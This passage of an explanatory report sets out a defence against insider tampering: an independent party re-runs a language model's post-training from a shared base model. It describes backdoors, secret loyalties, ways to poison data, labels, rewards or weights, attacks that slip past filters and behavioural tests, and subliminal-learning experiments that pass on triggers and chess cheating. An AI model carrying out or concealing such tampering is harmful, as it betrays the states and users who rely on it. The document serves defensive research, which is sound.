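# Re-running a model's post-training from a shared base model to check for tampering

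## What post-training does and why a second party would repeat it

A post-training re-run checks whether someone secretly altered a large language model during its development. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, which produces the *base model*. *Post-training* covers everything after that, and turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. In a re-run, a team independent of the original developers, the *second party*, repeats the post-training from the same base model and compares the result with the *original model* being checked.

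The check suits projects that several states or organisations run together, where each member has to rely on a model that other members' staff helped make. One engineer with the right access could change how the model behaves for everybody.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of the company's GPT-3 model, and showed both models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests, to explain gravity, then relativity, then the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that often appears in a list of similar lines. InstructGPT's response began "People went to the moon". GPT-3 already contained the facts about the moon landing, and OpenAI described its post-training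 as unlocking abilities that the model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, describes it as next-word prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. It therefore uses the same method as pretraining, but on different text. For example, a request to explain the moon landing might be paired with a good short explanation, and training raises the probability of each word in that explanation. After training on many thousands of such pairs, the model responds to requests by answering them. Language models can also write the responses used for training. The fine-tuning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other language models,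 according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Preference optimisation works on comparisons. A person or another model looks at two answers to the moon-landing request and picks the better one, perhaps because the other uses the word "trajectory" to a six-year-old. A common way to train on such choices comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who reduced the task to minimising a single loss:

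$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Their ratio ρ(*y*) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of *y*. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how closely training ties the model to the frozen copy, and 𝔼 takes the average over all pairs. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so ρ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves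 that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight in each update.

Swapping *y_w* and *y_l* in a pair makes that pair push the model in the opposite direction without changing the text of either answer. The formula also ties each stage to the one before, so a re-run whose fine-tuning produced slightly different weights begins preference optimisation with a different π_ref.

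In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards them. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, measured by KL divergence, which is how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ. A newer form replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a test of whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct. Such a rule could not grade the moon-landing answer, so requests like it still depend on preferences. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated Olmo 3's stages to study the detection of training data. It drew eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm rewards each answer relative to the others. Because the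 model generates part of its own training material during reinforcement learning, a small early difference between two runs can grow.

Safety training mostly uses these same methods on other material. Its examples and rewards teach the model to refuse a request for help with a poison, for example, but should not change the moon-landing answer. OpenAI's reason for it in 2022 was that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

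Developers order the stages of post-training differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, though one branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, with a further alignment stage at the end. A second party therefore needs the whole *recipe*, meaning everything that specifies a training run apart from chance: the data, code, settings and order of the stages.

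### What an insider could do

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how "bridge powers" might develop AI together. These are countries with real strength in AI but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool computing power, researchers and data. Shared pretraining could serve as a foundation for many uses, and companies in the member countries could concentrate on later work, including post-training. People who answer to different governments would then handle the same model, or models derived from the same base.

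Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, sort the possible attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. *Sabotage* makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or wasteful of computing power. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch most of this. *Subversion* makes the model work for the attacker. One form is a systematic political bias, which anyone can detect by asking enough political questions. Another is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. For example, a coding model might write sound software except when it sees the naming style of one government's contractors. A third is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden and deliberately instilled disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body.

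Sources use the last term differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on the attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations, without a trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also includes loyalties that a password switches on. The wider usage seems better for a checker because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, the same poisoning technique might produce a crude backdoor in a weak model and scheming in a more capable one.

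An insider has several places to act:

- **Data.** The insider adds fine-tuning examples in which the answer goes subtly wrong whenever a certain phrase occurs.
- **Labels.** The insider swaps the preferred and rejected answers in selected pairs.
- **Rewards.** The insider edits the scoring program or the reward model so that answers favouring one member state earn slightly more.
- **Weights.** The insider trains a private copy and puts it in place of the approved file.

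Forethought thinks the last of these is probably the easiest route wherever a company has no reliable protection against it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums (short codes that change if the file changes). These measures catch a swapped file, but not a file that was produced by a poisoned run and then given a valid signature.

Post-training is an attractive target for insiders. Anyone can plant text on the public web and hope that a pretraining run picks it up, but most post-training data are private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider can also study the filters and write poison to get past them, and they think it likely that developers vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data. They rate nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. In a joint project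 the two categories could easily overlap, since a member state's employees would have legitimate access. Executives pose a risk as well as junior staff, because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

Reading the training data will not always reveal the poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the bad examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. They also cite "inductive" backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour occurs anywhere in the training data. Questioning the finished model can also miss tampering. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that behavioural tests alone do not detect.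 Both kinds of inspection require the inspector to guess what to look for.

### The proposal to repeat only post-training

An attacker who wants to give a model a particular loyalty has to interfere with the process that makes it, such as by altering data or editing weights. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that this forces the attacker to work through an interface that the defenders control. If a different team repeats the process on different machines, without the attacker's involvement, its model should lack whatever the attacker added. Comparing the two models might then expose the addition even if nobody had thought to test for it. This depends on what the second team reuses, because training on the same poisoned file will reproduce the tampering.

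The first party gives the second party the base model and a description of its post-training recipe. The second party then repeats the chosen stages with its own staff, hardware and *seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. It gives both models the same tests and examines how far each model's weights have moved from the base model. If the models differ by more than untampered runs normally would, the parties look for the cause.

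Repeating pretraining as well would check more of the model's training, but the members of a joint project would struggle to afford it. Abecassis and colleagues justify pooling resources by the cost of a leading training run, which they project to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. States that joined because they couldn't sustain such spending alone are unlikely to pay for a second run. Post-training has been far cheaper. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's post-training used under 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, though reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share at some developers. Starting from one base model also makes the comparison cleaner. Separately pretrained models differ in many ways unrelated to tampering, but models with a common base start with identical weights, so all their differences arise in post-training. However, any tampering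 already in the base model will be present in both models.

As of December 2026, no joint project is known to have carried out such a re-run, and no published plan for a joint project is known to propose one. The blueprint from Abecassis and colleagues does not include one, although the project's members would nearly have the means, since they would share a base model and have several capable post-training teams. Forethought's defence plans rely on tamper-proof records of training data, audits of the finished model and protection against swapped weights. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono asks for a $250 million American pilot in which one set of teams attacks AI developers and another defends them. Banerjee and Aarne come closest when they call for methods of "deterministic, replicable training runs that can be independently audited", but they had in mind verifying training in general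 and did not work out a procedure for partners who share a base model.

The closest experiment is in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), which considers a client who rents cloud servers to train a model and fears that a provider will insert a backdoor. The client divides the training into short segments with a fixed number of updates, picks some at random, and sends each of those to several providers, who all start from the same weights. It then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Honest providers should return models that are close together. A dishonest provider has to train its model on the backdoor as well as the task, which should move that model away from the others. In a test where half the providers were malicious, each with a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them, and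 it remained accurate with as few as three servers. The paper also showed that an attacker could defeat an established detector, which searches a finished model for signs of known backdoors, just by lowering the learning rate.

This is good evidence that replication can reveal tampering without any description of the backdoor, but a joint project would face harder conditions. Jia and colleagues' client supplied the data and trusted it, while in a joint project the insider may have altered the data. They assumed that the malicious servers neither colluded nor used identical backdoors, and they had several servers to compare, while a joint project might have only two models. They also split training into short stretches to keep random differences between honest runs small, since those differences build up as training continues. Their tests used supervised learning on images and text. A post-training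 re-run goes through thousands of updates before the final comparison, possibly including reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

### Rebuilding software, and where the comparison fails

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Ken Thompson described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates readable source code into the binary file that a computer runs. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled the compiler itself, it inserted the code that did both of these things. After building the altered compiler once, the attacker could restore the original source, and each new version would still inherit the changes from the old binary even though its source showed nothing wrong.

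In David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, the checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of independent origin. The resulting binary will contain different bits from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should behave identically. The checker then uses this new binary to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the compilers and compilation is deterministic, the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect binary corresponds to its source, unless the independent compiler carries the same corruption.

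The broader practice is called reproducible builds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools obtains an identical binary. The practice works at scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites project statistics showing that about 96.9% of packages in one release of the Debian operating system are reproducible.

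A post-training re-run closely resembles all this. The base model and recipe correspond to source code, training to compilation, and the second party to Wheeler's independent compiler. Both checks need real independence, and neither can clean up a corrupt source that both sides share. The resemblance ends at Wheeler's last step, in which two compilers that differ internally but behave the same produce identical output from the same source, so a single mismatched bit is a finding. Language models have no comparable step, because further training does not make two models that behave alike identical.

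*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concluded in April that no independent party can recompute an AI model and detect tampering from a mismatched checksum. One technical reason is that, in computer arithmetic, the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different chips add in different orders, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times. By September, the company Gensyn had overcome this obstacle for one model, Open-1B, which *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents with its full pretraining data and every intermediate checkpoint. Open-1B fixes the order of these operations, so anyone can *replay* any training step on ordinary hardware and get the same weights to the last bit.

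Replay establishes that the developers ran the recipe they declared. If the declared data are poisoned, the replay still matches perfectly and reproduces the poisoning. A re-run with a fresh seed and independently prepared inputs can test the recipe itself, but the resulting model will have different weights and word some answers differently even if nobody tampered with either run. A second party that finds a difference therefore learns little until it knows how similar two untampered runs of the same recipe should be.

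## Which stages to repeat and what they cost

OpenAI's figure of under 2% for InstructGPT dates from 2022, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation are still cheap, but reinforcement learning is now the main cost of post-training a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). Whether a second party can afford the check therefore depends mostly on whether it repeats that stage, and how many times.

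### What developers have spent

The fullest public accounts are of Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured every stage in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Their figures for the reasoning version of the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model work out as follows.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with its two follow-up stages | 1,102,842 | 100% |
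| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | 1.6% |
| Preference optimisation | 661 | 0.06% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 8.7% |
| All post-training | 114,631 | 10.4% |

Morrison and colleagues count the fine-tuning as part of a base that two versions of the model share, but the table counts it as post-training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an April 2026 rental price of $2.49 per hour for the type of chip the Olmo team used. At that price, a complete re-run would cost about $285,000, and fine-tuning and preference optimisation alone would cost about $47,000. The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly used a seventeenth as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, and all of its post-training came to 2.3% of pretraining.

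The Chinese developer DeepSeek's published figures show post-training's share of compute rising. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. The post-training figure leaves out the compute used to train the model in DeepSeek's R1 series from which V3 learned its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, including 101,000 for a preliminary model. The total is about 5% of the compute used to pretrain the V3 base model from which R1 started. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and argues that developers of open models had been using too little compute for this stage.

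Evidence about closed frontier models is less direct. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write an industry newsletter, say the leading laboratories are intent on scaling up reinforcement learning, but the free part of their article doesn't give its share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used experiments on small models to estimate the best way to divide a fixed budget. Reinforcement learning's share of the total rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, or from 25% to 39% as a fraction of pretraining. Extending this trend to frontier models would be risky, because *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. Still, a planner should allow for a figure as high as 50%.

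A stage's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic or GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. If it runs at a third of the efficiency, a stage with 10% of pretraining's arithmetic takes 30% as many GPU-hours. The members of a joint project pay for GPU-hours, and they can read the actual figure from the project's logs.

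### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In supervised fine-tuning, the text already exists, so the model can process all the words of an example at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model must also keep writing new attempts, because each update to the model makes the old ones out of date.

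Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. According to Morrison and colleagues, generating them took 87% of the energy that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used in post-training after fine-tuning. The processors that updated the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. An update usually has to wait for the longest attempt in its batch, so extra processors shorten a run only up to a point. *Olmo 3* reports that the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make version 3.1. A second party can do several re-runs at the same time, but it can't cut each one to a few hours.

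Grading also takes compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running the grader, and the share of each varies with the task. Checking the final number in a mathematics answer takes almost no compute, but the method in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) needs 1,024 generated answers and 1,024 calls to a judging model for each problem before it makes a single update. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained an agent to do research online, used 3 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 750 for reinforcement learning.

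Agents also need environments to act in during training. A coding agent's environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, together with tests that pass once the agent has fixed the bug. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 environments for V3.2. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. A second party cannot repeat this stage without environments or graders, even if it has plenty of chips.

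Longer tasks will probably raise the cost further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers million-token tasks that end in a pass or fail, where each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information. It estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. Epoch AI has cautioned that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. The stage may still not get cheaper if developers use the gains to train on longer tasks.

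### The budget

Let *P* be the cost of pretraining, *s* the cost of the repeated stages as a fraction of *P*, and *k* the number of re-runs. The computing bill is then

$$C = k \times s \times P$$

A second party will usually want *k* above 1, because a single re-run cannot show how much runs without tampering differ by chance. The table gives the cost of re-running as a percentage of the pretraining cost.

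| Post-training cost (*s*) | 1 re-run | 6 re-runs | 19 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 190% |
| 50% | 50% | 300% | 950% |

When *s* is 1%, the check is cheap. At 10%, which is about where Olmo 3's reasoning model falls, one re-run is affordable, but six cost 60% as much as pretraining. At 50%, even one re-run is a major expense. Repeating the entire training once, including pretraining, costs (1 + *s*) × *P*. Post-training re-runs cost the same when *k* equals 1 + 1/*s*, which is 101 re-runs at 1%, 11 at 10% and 3 at 50%. Beyond that number, the partners would be spending enough to repeat the entire training, which would also check the base model.

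The formula assumes that the second party follows a finished recipe. Developers use far more compute searching for a recipe than they use on the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project, and over 91% in each post-training stage. Across the model family, reinforcement learning used about twelve times as many GPU-hours in total as its final runs did. Denain and Wu estimate from financial data that final training runs made up between about 10% and 23% of research computing costs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A second party that searched for its own settings would lose most of the saving.

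### Data, staff and access

Some costs occur only once, no matter how many re-runs follow. If *F* is their sum, the total cost is *F* + *k* × *s* × *P*, and *F* can be the larger term.

Producing the data may be the largest expense. The Olmo team spent 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a slower type of chip, generating synthetic data for post-training and filtering its prompts. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all of the model family's final training runs, including pretraining. A second party that remade all its data on this scale could use as much energy as it saved by skipping pretraining. Reusing the first party's data costs almost nothing but carries over any poison in it, so the choice of which data to remake affects the budget as much as the choice of which stages to repeat.

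The second party also needs engineers who can keep such a run going. *Olmo 3* reports that a set of preference optimisation runs needed about 18 hours, but the stage took several days because the computing cluster was unstable. The initial reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generation service that DeepSeek's engineers had to build to withstand hardware failures and interruptions. Few people have this experience, and in a joint project many of those who do may already work for the first party.

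The risk of giving a second party access is harder to estimate. In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR said that Anthropic had redacted from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR only had to study evidence and write about it, whereas a second party has to run the base model's weights, the training code and the graders, which are far more valuable to a competitor or a spy. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to expanding outside evaluators' access to a level comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

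Partners who trust each other less than that will need a guarded site with its own computing cluster. They could save money by using the first party's cluster, but an insider there might be able to interfere with the re-run too.

### Choosing the stages

Repeating all of post-training leaves only the base model unchecked, so the partners should look closely at where the base model ends. *Olmo 3* describes a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. An insider could plant examples there, before post-training officially starts. Midtraining and the long-text stage after it took about 53,000 GPU-hours for the larger model. Starting the re-run before them would raise its compute from 10.4% to about 15% of that used in pretraining, which seems worthwhile if the project kept the earlier checkpoint.

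For some recipes, repeating all stages means training many models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the word probabilities of more than ten of these specialists. A second party could use much less compute by reusing the specialists and repeating only the last step, but the new model might then learn a secret loyalty from one of them.

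At Olmo 3's prices, repeating only fine-tuning and preference optimisation nineteen times would cost about 32% as much as pretraining, against almost 200% for nineteen complete re-runs. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained 150 models of a billion parameters each with Tülu 3, an open recipe, and stopped before the reinforcement learning stages because those added no safety data. Skipping reinforcement learning was reasonable for a study of refusals under that recipe, but it would be a poor plan for a model like Anthropic's Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as well as to write code and solve scientific problems.

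This option leaves the rewards, graders and environments unchecked. The second party should compare its re-run with the original model as it stood just before reinforcement learning, so the first party must have saved that checkpoint. Someone must then separately establish that the finished model came from that checkpoint.

If a recipe has a distinct safety stage, repeating only that stage from a saved intermediate checkpoint can take even less compute. Apertus 1.5 might qualify, since it ends with a further alignment stage. Many recipes have no such stage. Tülu 3 mixes its safety examples into supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 combines reasoning, agent work and alignment with human preferences in one round of reinforcement learning. The larger weakness is that both models inherit everything that happened before the checkpoint, so an insider who knew the plan would tamper earlier.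 This option makes sense when the partners already suspect the safety stage in particular, but it is too narrow for a general check.

The remaining option is to re-run the post-training of a smaller sibling, a model that the first party trained with nearly the same recipe. Such models often exist already, because developers test recipes on them. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one. Complete post-training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 12,500 GPU-hours, a ninth of what the larger model took, so nineteen re-runs would take about 21% as much compute as the larger model's pretraining. Some evidence suggests that small models can stand in for bigger ones when measuring chance variation. Chang and colleagues found that re-runs from the same base model agreed about as closely at 150 million and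 300 million parameters as at a billion, though all of those models are far smaller than a frontier system.

Re-running post-training on a smaller sibling model can expose poisoned data or rewards that both models share, but it cannot detect whether an insider swapped the large model's weights or altered only the large run. Banerjee and Aarne also warned that poison may affect models of different sizes differently.

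For a model with costs like Olmo 3's, a mixture looks better than any single option. One complete re-run plus six re-runs of fine-tuning and preference optimisation would cost about 21% of pretraining, and nineteen sibling re-runs would cost about another 21%. If the partners must cut something, they should keep the complete re-run, because only it tests the finished model and the reinforcement learning that produced it. The cheaper runs help to interpret its result, but the six partial ones measure chance variation only up to the end of preference optimisation. If post-training costs half as much as pretraining, one complete re-run may be all the partners can afford, and they will have to estimate the variation from siblings.

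## What to hand over and what to make afresh

Once the partners have chosen which stages to repeat, they must decide what the second party gets from the first. Any ingredient that both parties use can carry tampering into both models, and comparing the models will then not reveal it. The second party can avoid this by making the ingredient afresh, but the models will then also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering, which makes a small hidden behaviour harder to find.

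Suppose an insider wants the model to favour one member state's suppliers, and has planted a few hundred fine-tuning answers that recommend them. If the second party trains on the same file, both models will favour those suppliers. If it writes its own answers instead, its model won't, but it may also be terser, more cautious or worse at chemistry than the original, simply because different people wrote its examples.

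### The ingredients one by one

| Ingredient | What sharing it can hide | What remaking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification (the document that sets out how the model should behave) | A slanted rule | The point of the comparison, since the two models would have different aims |
| Prompts (the requests the model practises on) | Planted triggers or a slanted choice of topics | Collection and filtering |
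| Demonstrations (example answers) | Answers with a hidden slant or trigger | Often the largest bill, in writers' time or computing |
| Preference labels | Swapped or slanted choices | Fairly little, though honest raters disagree |
| Reward model | A scorer that favours somebody's interests | New labels and a training run |
| Teacher model (a model that writes answers or whose word probabilities the new model copies) | Any trait of the teacher | A different teacher, perhaps a weaker one, with its own style |
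| Code | Altered filters, graders or training steps | Months of engineering and some new bugs |
| Settings | Values that help planted material take hold | A search for new values |
| Seed | A run that someone picked out of many | Nothing beyond ordinary chance differences |

The parties have to share the specification, but it is the easiest ingredient to inspect because it is short and in plain language. A government can object to any sentence it distrusts, which it could hardly do with two million worked solutions.

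Demonstrations are a harder case because they can take so much work to produce. A second party can save some of this work by keeping the first party's prompts and having a different model answer them. If the first party's teacher was a public model, the second party can also download its own copy from the publisher and collect new answers. This removes anything an insider edited into the old answers, but the new ones will still carry whatever traits the teacher has.

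Paying new raters to judge the same pairs of answers is comparatively cheap, and they should notice if someone swapped the labels. They would probably not notice if an insider only chose which pairs to keep. Feng, Springer and colleagues tested this kind of selection on public preference data in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A model trained on the selected pairs came to favour owls, although the selection had changed no answers or labels. The second party should therefore choose its own pairs as well as label them.

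Engineers from every member can review the code before the parties share it, and there is far less code than data to read. Thompson's compiler showed that clean source code does not guarantee a clean program, so the second party should at least build the reviewed code with its own tools. New settings are rarely worth the effort of searching for them.

### Three levels of independence

These choices combine into three useful levels. The base model is the same in all of them.

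| Level | Both parties share | The second party makes | Insider this could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | The whole recipe | A new seed | Someone who swapped or edited the weights, or whose run departed from the recipe |
| New data | Specification, code and settings | Prompts, demonstrations, labels and reward model | Also someone who poisoned the data, labels or reward model |
| Specification only | Specification | Also the code, graders, environments and settings | Also someone who tampered with the code, graders or settings |

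Graders that are programs, such as the tests for a coding task, count as code here. A reward model counts as data because it learns from labels.

A new-seed re-run tests whether the declared recipe produces the original model. It should reveal undeclared extra examples or a private copy slipped in at the end, but it will not reveal poison in the declared data. Jia and colleagues' experiment with rented servers used this kind of re-run.

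A new-data re-run would catch the insider who planted the supplier recommendations. It would miss an engineer who wrote a filter to delete examples critical of one government, because the shared code would delete them from the new data too. It would take a specification-only re-run to catch the engineer.

A more independent re-run can catch tampering by more insiders, but it also produces more honest differences, which are measured in the next section. A slight edit to the weights that might stand out in a re-run with only a new seed could be lost among the differences in a re-run from the specification alone. If the partners have the budget for only one complete re-run, it seems best to use new data, because insiders have good opportunities to poison private training data and reviewers can check the code in other ways. Partial re-runs with only a new seed can then show how much of the difference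 is due to chance.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Two sets of data are independent only if they have no common source, and much post-training data now comes from language models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

In their version of the experiment, Feng and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and prompted it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 25,800 of these lists. When prompted for its favourite animal, the student output "cat" 87% of the time.

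For that student, the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's weights in a limited number of directions. When they trained all of the student's weights on the same lists, the student output "cat" just 3% of the time.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning. The teacher's trait comes from some change to its starting weights. If the student starts from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student in a direction that agrees with that change, almost regardless of what the text is about. To find where the signal sits, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number had occurred. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the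 effect survived, but in OLMo models only 5% to 36% did. Someone reading the lists one at a time could not see a pattern in how often numbers occur.

More dangerous traits than a fondness for cats can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the others, so the trigger had passed along with the behaviour. In another test, the numbers came from a teacher that the researchers had steered to cheat at chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

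The students in those two tests learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which hold more information than the numbers alone. With the numbers alone, the French backdoor took fifty times as much data to transfer and peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test secret loyalties, which they consider hard to measure reliably. They describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen and make no claim about how often it would in practice.

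### When it fails

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a student model a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training. Without those instructions it did so in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a by-product of adapters.

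Later work by Feng and colleagues overturned that conclusion. A student with all of its weights in training also acquired the love of cats strongly when given 500,000 different number lists. Showing a student the same 10,000 lists forty times worked much less well. In preference optimisation, the result also depended on β, which sets how strongly the model is tied to its frozen copy. Students barely acquired the owl preference when β was 0.02, and acquired it more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04.

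Developers' own data sets, such as Olmo 3's 2.3 million worked solutions, are large enough for this to be a concern. But Feng and colleagues trained their student models only on one teacher's lists, whereas a developer mixes material from many sources, and it is unclear how much that weakens the effect.

The most important condition for a second party is how the teacher and student are related, because the second party can choose its own teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student of a dog-loving OLMo teacher chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Dubiński and colleagues found that a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters transferred to another Qwen model, raising its accuracy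 from 27.3% to 59.8%, but a Nemotron model scored only 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues searched more widely, with thousands of training runs on small models, and found some transfer between unrelated models. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much the preference had risen in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students (percentage points) |
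|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A different family therefore gives considerable but incomplete protection. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability, which a developer would notice.

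The protection is weaker when the student copies a teacher's word probabilities. In one common method, the student writes some text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every next word. Using this method, Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher had more effect than one built from the student's own base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden preferences can also pass between model families through normal-looking answers, even after paraphrasing.

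### When a model is only the judge

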